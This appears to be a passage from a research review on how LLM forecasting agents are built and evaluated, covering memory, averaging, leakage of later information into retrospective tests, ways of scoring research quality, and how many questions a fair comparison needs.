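An agent also combines evidence within a single run, as each search adds to what it has already read. Murphy's agent keeps a "belief state" in which, after every step, it writes its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open.

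On 400 ForecastBench questions, keeping this record raised the Brier Index of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0 points and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 2.0. GPT-5.4 did no better with it. Nearly all of the gain came from market questions, where the agents could see the market price. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 5.3 points on these, from 78.9. Repeating the price would have scored 81.5, so up to half of the gain could have come from staying closer to the price. The record also made separate runs agree more, so there is less to gain from averaging them.

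In a smaller test, Murphy deleted the older search results at each step and kept only the latest belief state and result. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, the agent scored 2.4 points higher without the full history, though the difference could be due to chance. A good summary may therefore keep most of the information the agent needs.

Tao and colleagues tested memory over several days by varying what Gemini 3.8 Flash carried forward between its forecasts on each ForecastGym question:

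| Memory | Final Brier score | Average change between forecasts | Changes in the same direction as the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous forecast, rationale and running notes | 0.218 | 4.5 points | 59% |
| Previous forecast and rationale only | 0.221 | 4.9 points | 59% |
| All earlier search results | 0.227 | 5.9 points | 49% |
| Nothing | 0.230 | 8.4 points | 50% |
| Keyword search of earlier results | 0.249 | 7.5 points | 46% |

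Notes did more to steady the forecasts than to improve their accuracy. Without any memory, the model changed its forecast nearly twice as much each time than with notes, and it was no more likely to move with the market than against it. The final scores differed much less, and only keyword search scored clearly worse than notes. Rereading everything took twice as much input as using notes, for about the same accuracy.

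But notes can preserve a mistake. Before the Norwegian central bank's interest-rate decision in September 2026, all four models tested wrote notes that stressed falling inflation. The models kept lowering their probability of a rate rise while the market price went up, and the bank raised its rate. A fresh run without the notes could have served as a check, but Tao and colleagues did not test the two kinds of run together.

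### Which methods have support

Averaging several runs has the best support. It improved on single runs in the tests by Alur and colleagues, Liptay and colleagues, and Murphy, and it needs no fitting to past questions. Adding a different model probably helps more than adding another run of the same one, unless the added model is much weaker. Recalibration can improve accuracy as much as averaging or more, but a builder needs the agent's past forecasts and their outcomes to know which way to correct new ones. The case for using supervising agents rests mainly on one small gain that Murphy's preliminary tests did not reproduce.

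None of these methods weighs a source by how often it has been right. Learned weights come closest, but they apply to whole forecasters, such as a model or a market, not to the newspapers, officials and analysts that an agent reads. Chen and colleagues use reliability sampling, in which the model reads the same item several times and gives it less weight if its readings disagree. This measures how consistently the model interprets the item, so a clearly written false report would easily keep its weight.

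A source's track record would be a better basis for weighting its claims. Suppose a space agency has announced a date before 60% of the launches that happened on time and 20% of those that were late. Its announcement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise a 20% forecast to 43%. If a social-media account made the same claim before 60% of the on-time launches and 50% of the late ones, its ratio is 1.2, and the forecast should rise only to 23%. On the Gaganyaan question, a table of each source's past announcements and their outcomes could have given the agents a reason to trust the head of the programme over social media.

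## Can tests on questions already settled be trusted?

Recalibrating an agent, or comparing two ways of averaging its forecasts, requires hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes. Live tests produce these slowly, but retrospective tests can be scored immediately. Builders can also change one part of the agent and rerun it on the same questions.

These advantages disappear if the agent can find the outcome. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, gave five models 61 settled questions from a live contest called FutureX and scored their answers out of 100. The models scored 48 to 69 with unrestricted web access, and 23 to 35 with a filter that removed later pages and pages that gave away the answer. The filter may also have removed some useful earlier pages, but most of the drop probably comes from agents losing the ability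 to look up the answer. Even with unrestricted access, the agents often failed because the page with the answer was gone, their searches missed it, or they misread or distrusted it.

Leakage can also mislead a builder. When the answers are on the web, an agent scores better the more it searches and the more confident it is, so a builder who tunes an agent on such a test will make it overconfident about questions that are still open.

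### How often date filters fail

Most retrospective tests have relied on a search engine's date filter or on the dates shown on the pages themselves. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited Google's filter on 393 settled questions from Metaculus. A model wrote 10 to 20 queries for each question, and the researchers collected about 100 pages per question that Google listed as older than the question. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded all 38,879 pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page had major leakage, meaning later information that strongly suggested the outcome. For 41%, at least one page contained the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. The model's grades exactly matched human grades on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

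Later information got past the filters in four ways:

- **Updated pages.** One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
- **Related-article boxes.** For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article with a box beside it that mentioned a launch in December 2023.
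- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave its last update as 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling absences.** A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggests the answer to a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each of which had at least one page that gave the answer.

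| Pages the model read | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Only pages without relevant later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with major leakage or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Leaked pages cut the Brier score by more than half, while leak-free pages hardly changed it. Search without leaks could still be useful, because the test had several limitations. It used one model, which could not follow up a lead, and its questions, chosen because each had a page that revealed the answer, may not be typical. Removing every page with relevant later information also removed many regularly updated pages, which may also have been among the best sources before the cutoff date.

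The effect of the leaked pages may not be typical either, because gpt-oss-120b seems unusually good at exploiting leaks. When Alur and colleagues compared models on MarketLiquid, this model got the best score, 0.108. But they found that 17% of its news queries had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and they dismissed the score as illusory.

Commercial search services built for language models have the same problem. Tao and colleagues took 60 settled ForecastGym questions and reran each question's original queries for current news and counterevidence. A model with access to the outcomes judged whether the search results nearly stated those outcomes.

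| Source of results | Outcome revealed, no date filter | Outcome revealed, with date filter | Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score with date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | No suitable filter | – |
| Tavily results stored before the outcome | 10% | – | 0.224 |

The stored results can't contain information from the future, so the 10% in the last row is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public, such as a review score above the threshold. Exa's filter removed results with a later date but let through the 61% that had no date. Serper's filter still let through some results with later dates. With Exa's filtered results, Gemini 3.8 Flash appeared to forecast far better than the market, which scored 0.176 on the full set of questions.

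Using recent questions reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 27% of the pages Google returned for 2025 questions, compared with 46% for 2021 questions, because publishers had had less time to update the pages. But date filters still let through the outcomes of many of ForecastGym's questions, which dated from September 2026.

### Ways to keep later information out

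Test designers have tried several stronger remedies. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), for example, lets agents search only a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Used in | What can still get through | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen corpus, ranked by a live search engine | BTF-2 | Hints in today's ranking of old pages | Pages that nobody collected |
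| News archive with its own ranking | FABench | No later pages | Many company and regulator pages |
| Live web pages screened by date | FABench | Pages that the reviewing model misjudges | Pages of uncertain date |
| Live web pages filtered using the answer | Agentic Time Machine | Undated pages that don't suggest the answer | Accurate forecasts from before the event |
| Search results stored while questions are open | ForecastGym | No later pages | The choice of what to search for |
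| Live search, with a model flagging leaks | Alur and colleagues' tests | Leaks that the model misses | Clean responses flagged by mistake |
| Reddit archive | Hindcast | No later posts | Everything outside 20 Reddit forums |

BTF-2's pages all date from before the outcomes, but a present-day search engine determines which ones the agent sees. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show how this can leak information about later events. When they searched Google for "jan 6" and restricted the results to before 2020, articles on US politics ranked highly, although the date gained its political meaning only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Similarly, an article about an obscure bill might rank higher because the bill later passed.

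Some indirect evidence suggests that this effect is small in BTF-2. Three of the four models that researched its questions scored about the same with their own research as with summaries written from the live web in October 2025. If today's rankings had revealed many outcomes, all four should have done clearly better with their own research, though the two conditions also differed in other ways.

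FABench's reviewing model screens each web page without seeing the question or its answer. To check the screening, Wang and colleagues had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. In the second review, the model flagged later information in only 14 pages (0.5%) that it had passed in the first. It may have missed other leaks both times.

Even a 0.5% error rate can matter for an agent that searches a lot. In the runs with only screened web search, the reviewer checked about 250 pages per question for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, counting repeats, and about 31 for Claude Opus 5.5. With a 0.5% error rate, DeepSeek's searches would have returned about one leaking page per question, and Claude's about one for every seven questions. If those pages had mattered much, switching from the archive to the web should have helped DeepSeek far more than Claude. On the questions that every model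 answered, the switch improved both models' scores by about 0.9 points on the Brier Index. This suggests that the leaks had little effect, though the margins of error are wide.

Agentic Time Machine's filter has access to the answer, so it can also remove accurate forecasts made before the event. Suppose seven analysts rightly expected an interest-rate rise and three did not. If the filter removes four of the seven accurate forecasts, the agent is left with three on each side. The agent's score may then be too low, especially on questions where good evidence existed.

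Chai and colleagues defend the filter by showing that, across 11 runs, scores on filtered tests correlated at 0.92 with scores on live FutureX questions. But the runs came from only five methods, four of them built on the same GPT-5.4 model. The correlation would also be unchanged if the filter lowered every score by the same amount.

Alur and colleagues checked 502 responses by hand to test the model they used to flag leaks. It caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 clean responses. Dropping all flagged responses barely changed the Brier score, but would have left about a third of the leaks in place. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags worsened the score by 0.0007. Unless the leaks the model missed were much more helpful than those it caught, leakage had little effect on the overall score.

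ForecastGym's stored results avoid these doubts, but they can't show how well an agent would do with its own search queries. Testing a new search strategy requires a new round of live collection.

### What a model remembers from training

An archive cannot remove what a model learned in training. Developers publish a training cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date is only a rough guide. One version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a possible visit in October.

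A model's release date is a safer limit. All four of ForecastGym's main models came out before its questions opened. Seven of FABench's eight came out after its cutoff date of 1 July 2026, and only three of those seven have a published training cutoff. Wang and colleagues point out that no model scored above 55.0 on the Brier Index without search, so none seems to have known the outcomes in general. But a model could have known a few. If GPT-6 Astra had learned 14 of the 287 outcomes in training, its score without search would have risen by only about one point.

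This kind of contamination is less of a problem for measuring how much search helps than for ranking models. A model that remembers an outcome also forecasts better without search, so the measured gain from search will tend to be too small.

### Questions chosen with the outcome in view

The choice of questions can also give away answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An agent that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out yes, because the question has already settled and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of questions in one early benchmark had settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason.

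FABench has the same weakness. Some of its questions have deadlines as late as the end of 2026 but had settled by 17 September. When a question asks whether something will happen by December and settles in September, the answer is usually yes. The software that ran the two GPT-6 models also showed them the date of the run. It isn't clear how many questions this affects or whether either model used the clue. The closed-book runs used the same questions, though, so the clue probably doesn't explain the gain from search.

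Questions written from later news reports have a different bias, because reporters mostly cover things that happened. One such set includes the question of whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

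Wang and colleagues had language models write most of the questions in FABench. For geopolitics, sport, culture, weather and some health questions, the models searched the open web and could have seen the outcomes. For finance, economics, politics and technology, the models used only sources from before the cutoff date.

Hindcast's choice of markets favours search most directly. For each market, a model searched the Reddit archive for evidence on both sides, and Ye and colleagues kept the market only if the posts strongly supported the side that later won. From these they chose 216 markets with a balance of yes and no outcomes. Search improved the Brier scores of eight of nine open models, by up to 23%. But the test leaves out markets where Reddit posts favoured the losing side, so it can't show how much searching Reddit helps in general.

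It does show that search can hurt even on favourable questions. Most of the entertainment markets were about whether a song would top the US chart. Few songs do, and without search the models were usually right to predict that a song wouldn't. With search, they often took fans' excitement as evidence that it would.

### How much leakage remains

The best evidence that careful retrospective tests work comes from FABench's archive, which gave about four fifths of the average gain from search without using any later pages. Screened web search improved the Brier score by only about 0.008 more than the archive did, and some of that difference probably comes from legitimate pages that the archive lacks. In ForecastGym, by comparison, leaked results improved Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by 0.03 to 0.14. Screening therefore seems to remove most of the effect of leaked results.

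This argument depends on the web's legitimate pages being at least as useful as the archive. If they are less useful, leaks could account for more than 0.008. Results with the archive show that search without leaks can help, but it doesn't always. On FABench's 232 earlier questions, the archive lowered the scores of two of the three models tested.

The gains on finance and economics are the most trustworthy because the archive alone was enough to produce them and the questions came mostly from earlier sources.

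### Which published results hold up

Leakage can't affect results from live tests, including ForecastBench's rankings, the Metaculus tournaments and Alur and colleagues' test on 64 open markets. ForecastGym's comparisons of models and search services are also safe, because the agents read only stored results. Alur and colleagues' finding that search improves forecasts on ForecastBench probably holds too. The gain of 0.009 is far larger than the change from removing flagged responses, and their live test is consistent with it.

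Leakage makes agents look better than they are, so poor results can also be trusted fairly well. Leakage can't explain why the agents in *Do Your Own Research* did worse than a constant 50% forecast, or why Alur and colleagues' agent did worse than the market price on MarketLiquid. TimeSeek's agents had only a date filter to keep out leaks and still did worse than late market prices. They did better than early prices, but that result needs another test because leaks could have helped them.

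Possible leaks also weaken the evidence that agents add something to market prices. On MarketLiquid, mixing the agent's forecast with the price improved the Brier score by only about 0.005. A leaked outcome would give the agent information that the price lacks. If the agent had known the answer to about 8% of the questions, giving its forecasts a third of the weight would have produced the whole gain, even if they added nothing on the other questions. Few search results leaked outcomes, but the agent ran many searches per question, and Alur and colleagues report the effect of removing leaks only for ForecastBench. They could repeat the mixture test without this risk on the 1,750 open markets that their agent forecast in August 2025, many of which should have settled by now.

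## How to measure the research itself

Even a test with no leaks scores only the final forecast. Researchers disagree about whether to score the evidence as well.

The best argument for relying on accuracy is that it is hard to fake. An agent can improve its expected Brier score only by giving better probabilities, and nobody has to decide what good research looks like. Scoring evidence requires a judge, who may reward research that looks thorough but doesn't help. When Yang and colleagues graded models' explanations, higher grades were associated with only slightly better forecasts.

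The best argument for scoring the evidence is that outcomes arrive slowly, depend partly on luck and don't show what went wrong. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, looked for errors in 150 research records on 30 live Polymarket questions. Agents that overstated evidence or changed their probabilities without good reason picked the right outcome about as often as agents that made no such errors. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad research, but the result could also mean that these errors do little harm. Thirty questions are also too few to rule out a sizeable effect, and counting only right and wrong answers ignores how confident each forecast was.

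Chai and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence. A model graded each stretch of an agent's research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping, using only what the agent could have known at the time. Stretches with fabricated facts or other serious violations scored −1. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to earn higher grades. Its Brier score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, although the training used no outcomes. So research grades can capture something that matters for accuracy. But the result was fragile. When the model received one grade for a whole run instead of one per stretch, the same training method left its ForecastBench score almost unchanged and worsened its Polymarket score from 0.221 to 0.238.

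An average Brier score can also hide good research. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions have a 50% chance of yes and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% on all the other questions scores about 0.125. One who answers 5% on every rare-event question but improves their Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and looks better.

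Forecast accuracy should still be the final test, because the purpose of the research is to improve the forecast. Scoring the evidence also makes sense, but a measure of evidence is worth trusting only if agents that do well on it also forecast more accurately.

### What the simple measures catch and miss

The **gain over a closed-book forecast** is the easiest measure to collect, and it shows how much research improved a particular agent's forecasts. It doesn't separate finding evidence from using it, and it depends heavily on what the model already knows. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 answered 69% of 120 questions correctly without search, but only 53% of the 55 that opened after its training cutoff, which implies about 83% on the other 65. Some of those 65 may have been easier, but the model had probably also learned some of the outcomes, which leaves little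 for search to add. Outdated knowledge can instead inflate the gain, as with the o3 agent that Alur and colleagues tested, because part of the gain comes from correcting the model's own confident mistakes.

**Gain from another agent's evidence.** One model forecasts from the evidence that agent A collected and then from agent B's, much as Tao and colleagues did with search services. This isolates the effect of the evidence while still scoring forecasts against real outcomes. A weak forecasting model may overlook the best evidence, so the test needs more than one. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) applies the same idea to search tools by having agents answer difficult questions from a fixed collection of documents. In its tests, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a simple keyword search tool and 70.1% with a better one, while making fewer searches.

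**The share of decisive facts an agent finds** comes closest to what people mean by good research, but someone has to list those facts. Researchers could build the list by pooling agents' notes. Ye and colleagues did something similar to estimate how much new evidence had appeared between two forecast dates. They counted the dated facts in the notebooks of all the models except the one they were assessing. They warn that the pool leaves out anything that no model found.

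Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they failed to catch, which could also be used to estimate how many relevant facts agents failed to find. Suppose one agent finds 60 relevant facts, another finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The second agent found two thirds of the first agent's facts. If it found two thirds of all the relevant facts, there are 75 in total, and neither agent found five of them. Agents tend to find the same easy facts, so the true number of missed facts would be higher.

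**Quality, date and independence of sources.** A reviewer can check whether a source is official, whether it is the latest version, and whether ten articles rest on one interview. These checks would have caught the agents that trusted social media over the head of India's space programme. But a measure of independence can reward an agent for ignoring news altogether. In a small test with invented data, *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) compared ways of updating a forecast when later reports repeated an earlier source. Counting each source once cut false updates from 27.1% to 2.4%, but it also cut the number of lasting changes detected from 22 out of 24 to none. A fair test should therefore include both copies and new independent reports, and check that the agent responds to the independent ones.

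**Cost.** An agent that runs for an hour may find more than one that runs for five minutes, so a comparison without costs can mislead. On BTF-2, FutureSearch's stronger system cost $1.13 more per question than the Claude Opus 4.6 agent and scored 0.011 better, according to Liptay and colleagues. That is well worth paying for a major investment decision but may not be for screening 10,000 minor questions. Prices change quickly, so testers should also record the number of searches and pages. These counts measure effort and shouldn't earn any credit by themselves.

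### WorldReasoner's three scores

*WorldReasoner*, which Chi and colleagues published in June 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to score evidence separately from outcomes. It has 345 settled questions (97 from Polymarket and 248 from news stories) and a collection of 14,141 dated articles. Each agent receives a simulated date, usually about halfway between a question's opening and its settlement, and a program hides any article with a later date.

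The outcome score covers accuracy, the Brier score and a logarithmic score. The evidence score is "source precision", the share of the agent's sources that also appear in a reference set for the question. For the reasoning score, the agent draws a graph of events and the causal links between them. "Key-event recall" is the share of the five most important reference events that appear in this graph. A reference event counts as appearing if the graph contains an event with similar wording and a date within seven days of the correct one.

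The reference set comes from a "hindsight graph". After a question settles, one agent collects articles and writes an explanation of the outcome. Another agent turns the explanation into dated events and links, then rates how strongly each event affected the outcome and how confident it is in that rating. An event's importance is the product of the two ratings. Each graph needs more than ten events, at least 20 supporting articles and a causal chain of at least three steps. If a graph falls short, the agent adds events and tries again, which may encourage padding.

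Human reviewers checked 492 of the events and accepted 336 (68%). They rejected 113 (23%) because the source didn't support the event, the date was wrong, or nobody could verify that it happened as described. They left the other 43 undecided. An agent can therefore lose points for omitting an event that didn't happen as described.

Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions, leaving out any question that opened before a model's training cutoff. The table shows averages for the six settings. The Brier scores are approximate because they weight each model's score by its total number of questions.

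| Setting | Correct answers | Brier score | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 58.7% | 0.24 | – | – |
| Closed-book, with a causal graph | 56.6% | 0.25 | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 0.20 | 62.9% | – |
| Search, with a causal graph | 64.4% | 0.22 | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search up to one day before settlement | 74.7% | 0.19 | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Unrestricted live web | 88.8% | 0.10 | – | 10.5% |

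Search raised accuracy by ten percentage points. Asking agents to draw a graph as well lowered it by four points, although graphs drawn with search included twice as many key events as those drawn without it. Chi and colleagues conclude that agents can find relevant evidence and still fail to turn it into a good probability. The last row is not a fair test of forecasting, because an agent on the live web could look up the outcome.

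For at least one model, measuring only accuracy exaggerates the harm from drawing graphs. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 58.2%, but its Brier score barely changed, from 0.181 to 0.182. Many of its forecasts probably moved only slightly, from one side of 50% to the other.

### Evidence that looks relevant only in hindsight

The larger problem with *WorldReasoner* is that the reference evidence depends on the outcome. Suppose an agent finds ten good reports, of which seven suggest that a bill will pass and three suggest that it won't. The bill fails, and the explanation of why it failed draws only on those three. If the agent cited all ten reports, its source precision is 30%. If it cited only the three, its source precision is 100%, even though it ignored most of the evidence.

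This could explain part of the main result on evidence. Among agents that searched and drew a graph, source precision was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones. When agents searched without drawing a graph, the gap was only about two points. Chi and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that better sources go with correct answers. But an agent that expects the right outcome will naturally cite articles that point towards it, and those articles are likely to appear in an explanation of the outcome.

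Timing causes a similar problem for key-event recall. The reference events run up to the day the question settles, but the agent usually forecasts from the halfway point, when some of the five key events may not have happened yet. The agent can match those only by predicting them. A recall of 9.8% doesn't mean agents missed 90% of the important evidence available to them.

Chi and colleagues checked the graphs against market prices. On 81 Polymarket questions, the overall direction of the events matched the overall movement of the price 75% of the time. This is weak support, because the price and the graph should both end up pointing to the outcome. Single events matched the price movements around them in only 60% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

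People who don't know the outcome could make a better reference list by marking the facts that should raise or lower a forecast. The agent that cited all ten reports on the bill would then get the high score it deserves.

### Research tasks with known answers

General tests of web research avoid the problem of luck by asking questions that already have answers. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) contains 89 tasks in eight categories, and skilled people worked out the answers. Agents search a large frozen set of web pages and do about as well as they do on the live web. *A guide for LLM-assisted web research*, from the same team, covers 12 models that all used the same search tools, and 11 commercial research products that the team ran once each.

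Such a test can show that an agent is bad at finding things, which a forecasting score can't show by itself. Developers can also use it to tune an agent without involving the outcomes of forecasting questions. Liptay and colleagues, for example, used a search agent whose instructions and tools FutureSearch had tuned on *Deep Research Bench*. But the tasks specify what to look for, while a forecasting agent also has to work out that it should look for a union's strike record or the date of a climate summit.

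*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a different test with almost the same name, scores the reports that agents write for 100 PhD-level tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each report by comparing it with a reference report from Google's own research agent, which is built on the same model. Google's agent came first among the specialised research agents in the paper's table. It may have been the best, but the ranking is hard to trust because the judge and the reference reports come from the same model family as the agent. A well-written report may also lack the facts that a forecast depends on.

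### How many questions a test needs

Most comparisons of forecasting agents use too few questions to detect the differences that matter. The number needed depends on how much the gap between two forecasters' scores varies from question to question. If that gap has standard deviation σ, the 95% interval around the average gap over n independent questions is about ±1.96σ/√n.

BTF-2 provides a realistic value for σ. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3.0 Pro by 0.009 on its 1,417 questions, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.016, or ±0.007. Working backwards, σ is 0.007 × √1417 / 1.96, or about 0.134. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, a test needs about

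n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / d)²

questions. For a difference of 0.01, that is about 1,400. With only 54 questions, the number that Wang and colleagues could compare with market prices, the interval is about ±0.036. A test of that size would usually miss an improvement as large as the entire gain from search that Alur and colleagues measured.

σ depends on how similar the two forecasters are. From the intervals that Liptay and colleagues report, σ was about 0.085 for FutureSearch's stronger system compared with the mean of four agents, and about 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 compared with Grok 4.20. The table shows how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

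| True difference in Brier score | Very similar forecasters (σ = 0.085) | Two versions of Gemini (σ = 0.134) | Very different forecasters (σ = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 140 | 350 | 780 |
| 0.01 | 570 | 1,400 | 3,100 |
| 0.005 | 2,300 | 5,600 | 12,500 |

Liptay and colleagues say BTF-2 can detect differences of 0.004. That is optimistic, because even with a σ of 0.085, a true difference of that size would reach statistical significance less than half the time.

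To compare two agents, testers should calculate a confidence interval for the difference between their scores on the same questions, not compare the intervals around each score. Much of the uncertainty in each score on FutureSearch's BTF-3 leaderboard comes from how hard the questions happened to be, which affects every agent. Two agents' intervals can therefore overlap even when a question-by-question comparison shows a clear difference.

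These calculations also assume that the questions are independent. Many political and economic questions depend on the same election, so an agent that confidently picks the winner can rank first by luck. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. Running an agent several times on each question averages out the variation between its runs, but it can't make up for too few events.

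Measures of evidence have an advantage because they don't depend on how events turn out. Suppose one agent finds 10 percentage points more of the important facts than another, and this gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. About 70 questions would be enough to detect the difference. Needing so few questions is the strongest practical reason to score evidence, provided that finding more of those facts improves forecasts.

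### Live tests, stored evidence and prices

Live tests need no defence against leakage, and agents can use the whole web. ForecastBench and FutureX are the largest, but they test rather different kinds of research.

ForecastBench's original pool had 6,402 questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed fixed templates, according to a breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. An agent can do well on these mainly by looking up past figures. The market questions need more varied research, so testers should report the two kinds separately.

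*FutureX* (2025) describes a system that wrote about 500 questions a week from 195 websites. Most are open-ended, such as which car will rank first on a Chinese review site on a given date. The designers kept only 36 of one week's 193 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, because guessing gets half of such questions right. Each agent has 30 minutes per question, and a program collects the correct answers later. This tests whether an agent can find recent figures on unfamiliar sites. But the main scores count correct answers and ignore probabilities, so they don't measure whether research made an agent suitably confident.

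The two tests can also rank agents differently. In results that Chai, Liao and colleagues collected in September 2026, Kimi K2.6 came first on FutureX, while the model they trained themselves came first on ForecastBench.

The main drawback of measuring research with live tests is that nobody can repeat them, because the questions and the news keep changing. Saving every page agents see during a live test would partly solve this, since other models could read the same pages later.

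Testers also have to decide whether to show agents market prices, which a sensible user would want them to check. Paleka and colleagues propose giving agents the price and measuring how much they improve on it. Chai, Liao and colleagues instead kept the price out of the forecast and subtracted each agent's Brier score from the market's. Every agent did worse than the market, the best by 0.012. A test should also check whether combining the agent's forecast with the price is more accurate than the price alone. Ideally, each agent would forecast once without the price and once with it.

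### Letting models write the questions

Writing and settling 1,400 test questions by hand is impractical. Bosse and colleagues automated the question writing, starting from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Agents turned these into 14,073 draft questions, and other agents checked whether each was interesting, clear and possible to settle. The checks left 1,499 questions, most of which later became BTF-2.

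Expert forecasters accepted about three quarters of a sample of 149 questions, called 17% trivial or dull, and rejected 8% as flawed. Bosse and colleagues estimate from a separate check of 100 questions that about 4% were impossible to settle properly, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Settling a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, so settling 1,400 would take about 300 hours.

The automatic system settled about 5% of questions wrongly. In the check of 100 questions, two had the wrong answer and the system should have cancelled two more. Wrong answers distort the scores of the best forecasters most. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast scores 0.0025, but it scores 0.9025 if the system wrongly records that the event happened. An error rate of 2% would add about 0.018 to the average score of a forecaster this accurate and nothing to the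 score of one who always says 50%.

These mistakes may also affect the questions that test research best. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. The settling agents found no news and got the answer wrong, because the information was in a database that they hadn't searched properly. A forecasting agent that researched better could have lost points for a correct forecast. People should therefore check a random sample of answers, and also any question on which the strongest agents confidently disagree with the recorded outcome.

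Automatically generated questions can also have patterns that an agent could learn. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to no. An agent that knew this rule could score well without reading anything. Including a closed-book forecast in every test would show how much of the score comes from such rules.

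### Distant and conditional questions

Agents' good results come mostly from questions that settle within months. In *WorldReasoner*, half of the questions ran for 86 days or less, and agents that searched and drew graphs were right 62% to 65% of the time early in a question's run and 77% to 80% of the time a day before it settled. These results are weak evidence of how well agents can forecast long-term questions, such as whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040. Nobody can score that forecast for years, but people can already check whether the agent found the main trials, the expert estimates and the obstacles.

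Good short-term forecasters may also do badly on unprecedented changes. Alexander reports that this summer top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem this year. He cites this as an example of how they have underestimated AI progress every year.

Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else does, for example how likely a stock-market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and it is working on a new test. Experts there think the systems are still worse than the best superforecasters. Testing also takes many conditional questions, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, a test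 needs 7,000 questions to produce 1,400 scores.

People often want to know whether the condition would cause the result, which is even harder to determine. For example, a bad economy might bring the Democrats to power and then continue, without their having caused it. The institute plans to study this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

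Randomised experiments provide causal answers. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to write questions about the effects that economists would find, based only on their preregistered plans, and GPT-6 Astra to review the questions. Neither model had the published papers, so the results couldn't influence the choice of questions. But the 14,103 questions came from only 39 papers, or about 360 per paper. If the score differences for questions from the same paper had a correlation of just 0.1, the whole set would provide about as much information as 380 independent questions.

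### Whether the research helps people

Many users want an agent's research to inform their own judgement. The best-known trial of such help is now mainly of historical interest. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues randomly assigned 991 people to one of three chat assistants in November 2023 and asked them to forecast six numbers, such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble at the end of the year. Two of the assistants ran on GPT-4 Turbo. One was told to follow the habits of superforecasters, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was not supposed to give forecasts.

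People using the well-instructed assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people using the badly instructed one made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. Leaving out one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, changed the figures to 41% and 29% and put the well-instructed assistant clearly ahead, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. Although the trial had hundreds of participants, it had only six questions, so it can't show which kind of advice is generally better. Neither GPT-4 Turbo assistant could search the internet, so the trial didn't test research either.

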